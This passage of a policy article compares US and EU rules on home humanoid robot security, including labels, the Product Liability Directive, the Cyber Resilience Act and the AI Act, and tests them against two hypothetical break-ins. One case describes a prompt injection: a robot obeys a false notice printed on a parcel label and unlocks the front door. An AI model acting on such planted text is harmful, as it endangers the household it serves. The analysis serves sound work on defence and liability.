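Lower sales would leave fewer humanoids for an attacker to reach in American homes but would not make each one safer. IDC also finds that Europe buys more than twice as many of these robots as the United States. European security rules might therefore affect more robot designs worldwide than the American restriction does, since a maker that has built an ownership check for the European market has little reason to remove it from robots sold elsewhere.

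### Labels that buyers can compare

Supporters of security labels point out that people already compare refrigerators by energy rating. If the box showed that a robot had passed a security test, careful makers could charge more and careless ones would lose sales, and officials wouldn't have to write rules for machines that don't exist yet.

The FCC created a voluntary cybersecurity label, the US Cyber Trust Mark, in 2024. A product that passes tests based on federal guidelines can carry a shield logo and a code that links to details such as how long the maker will support it. The testing company UL Solutions was to run the scheme, but the FCC opened an inquiry into its links with China in 2025, and UL withdrew that December. A year later, no home robot with the mark appears to be on sale. The scheme also excludes anything on the FCC's Covered List, so the foreign-made robots that many buyers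 would most want to compare can't earn the label.

Even a working label would be a rough guide, because the test covers one version of a product and an update can change a humanoid's abilities overnight. A label also helps only the person who chooses the robot, and the cleaner and the four-year-old in the example home have no say in the purchase.

### Making the maker pay

Liability law applies after someone has been hurt, but the prospect of a lawsuit can change what a maker does beforehand. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, through national laws that each member state must pass. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless.

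The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker can be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to provide one needed for safety, as long as the software remained under the maker's control. Courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements and how a product may affect other products connected to it, such as a lock linked to a humanoid robot.

A family would struggle to prove a fault inside an AI model without help, so the EU's Product Liability Directive lets courts order a maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if the maker broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could help a family's claim under the directive.

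A maker can't reduce what it owes a victim by blaming the hacker who used the flaw. This may be the directive's most important rule for home robots, because the hacker will often be unknown or in another country.

But the directive allows compensation only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. An invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself. If a stranger watched a child in the bath through a robot's camera, the family would usually have to turn to data protection law.

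The United States has no equivalent federal law. Product liability varies by state, and courts disagree about whether software alone is a product. California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features since 2020. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did with Ring, but it usually acts after the harm has occurred.

### Two break-ins under these rules

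Suppose a maker's cloud fails to check who owns each humanoid, and a stranger uses the flaw to watch families and light burners in dozens of kitchens. In a separate incident, a robot obeys a false notice printed on a parcel's label and unlocks the front door. If both happened after all the European rules had taken effect, to robots those rules covered, the results might be:

| Rule | Cloud flaw across the fleet | Hostile label |
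|---|---|---|
| UK connected-product law | No clear breach | No clear breach |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Clear breach | Arguable |
| Machinery Regulation | Probable breach for the burners, if the robot counts as machinery | Doubtful for an unlocked door |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers burns and fire damage, but not spying alone | Covers injury or damage, but theft is uncertain |
| FCC restriction | No duty to fix the flaw | No duty to resist the label |
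| US Cyber Trust Mark | Testing might find the flaw, if the maker volunteers | No clear requirement |

The cloud flaw is the easier case because the Cyber Resilience Act requires protection against unauthorized access and covers the server. Once the maker learned of the attack, it would have 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. The same maker could comply with the UK law by having unique passwords, a public contact and a published support date, and still leave the server unsecured.

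The hostile label is a harder case because nobody gained access to the robot in the usual sense. The robot read the words correctly and used a permission the parent had given it. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to protect commands from unauthorized manipulation, but a lawyer could argue that the label added a new command without changing the parent's.

The act also forbids the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is well known and nobody can yet prevent it completely, so hardly any robot with a language model could go on sale if regulators counted it as such a vulnerability. But if they didn't, the maker of a robot that obeys every sign it sees might face no penalty. Under a workable reading, regulators would check whether the maker had limited what a misled model can do, for example by requiring the parent's approval before an outside door opens.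 The act's duties to limit attack surfaces and reduce the effects of incidents support that reading, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

The Machinery Regulation was written with physical hazards in mind, so it would fit better if the label had told the robot to put a towel on a hot burner rather than open the door to a burglar. The EU's AI Act directly addresses inputs designed to make a model err, but only for high-risk systems, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the Act's duties for those systems. Whether a home robot counts as high-risk would depend largely on whether its AI performs a safety function and whether other product law requires an outside assessment.

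Liability might then fill part of the gap. A court could decide that people are entitled to expect a robot not to follow instructions on a parcel, whether or not the maker had broken a specific rule. The maker would struggle to argue that the problem was still unknown to science. But if the burglar only took a laptop, the family would have to persuade the court that theft counts as property damage, which the directive doesn't clearly say.
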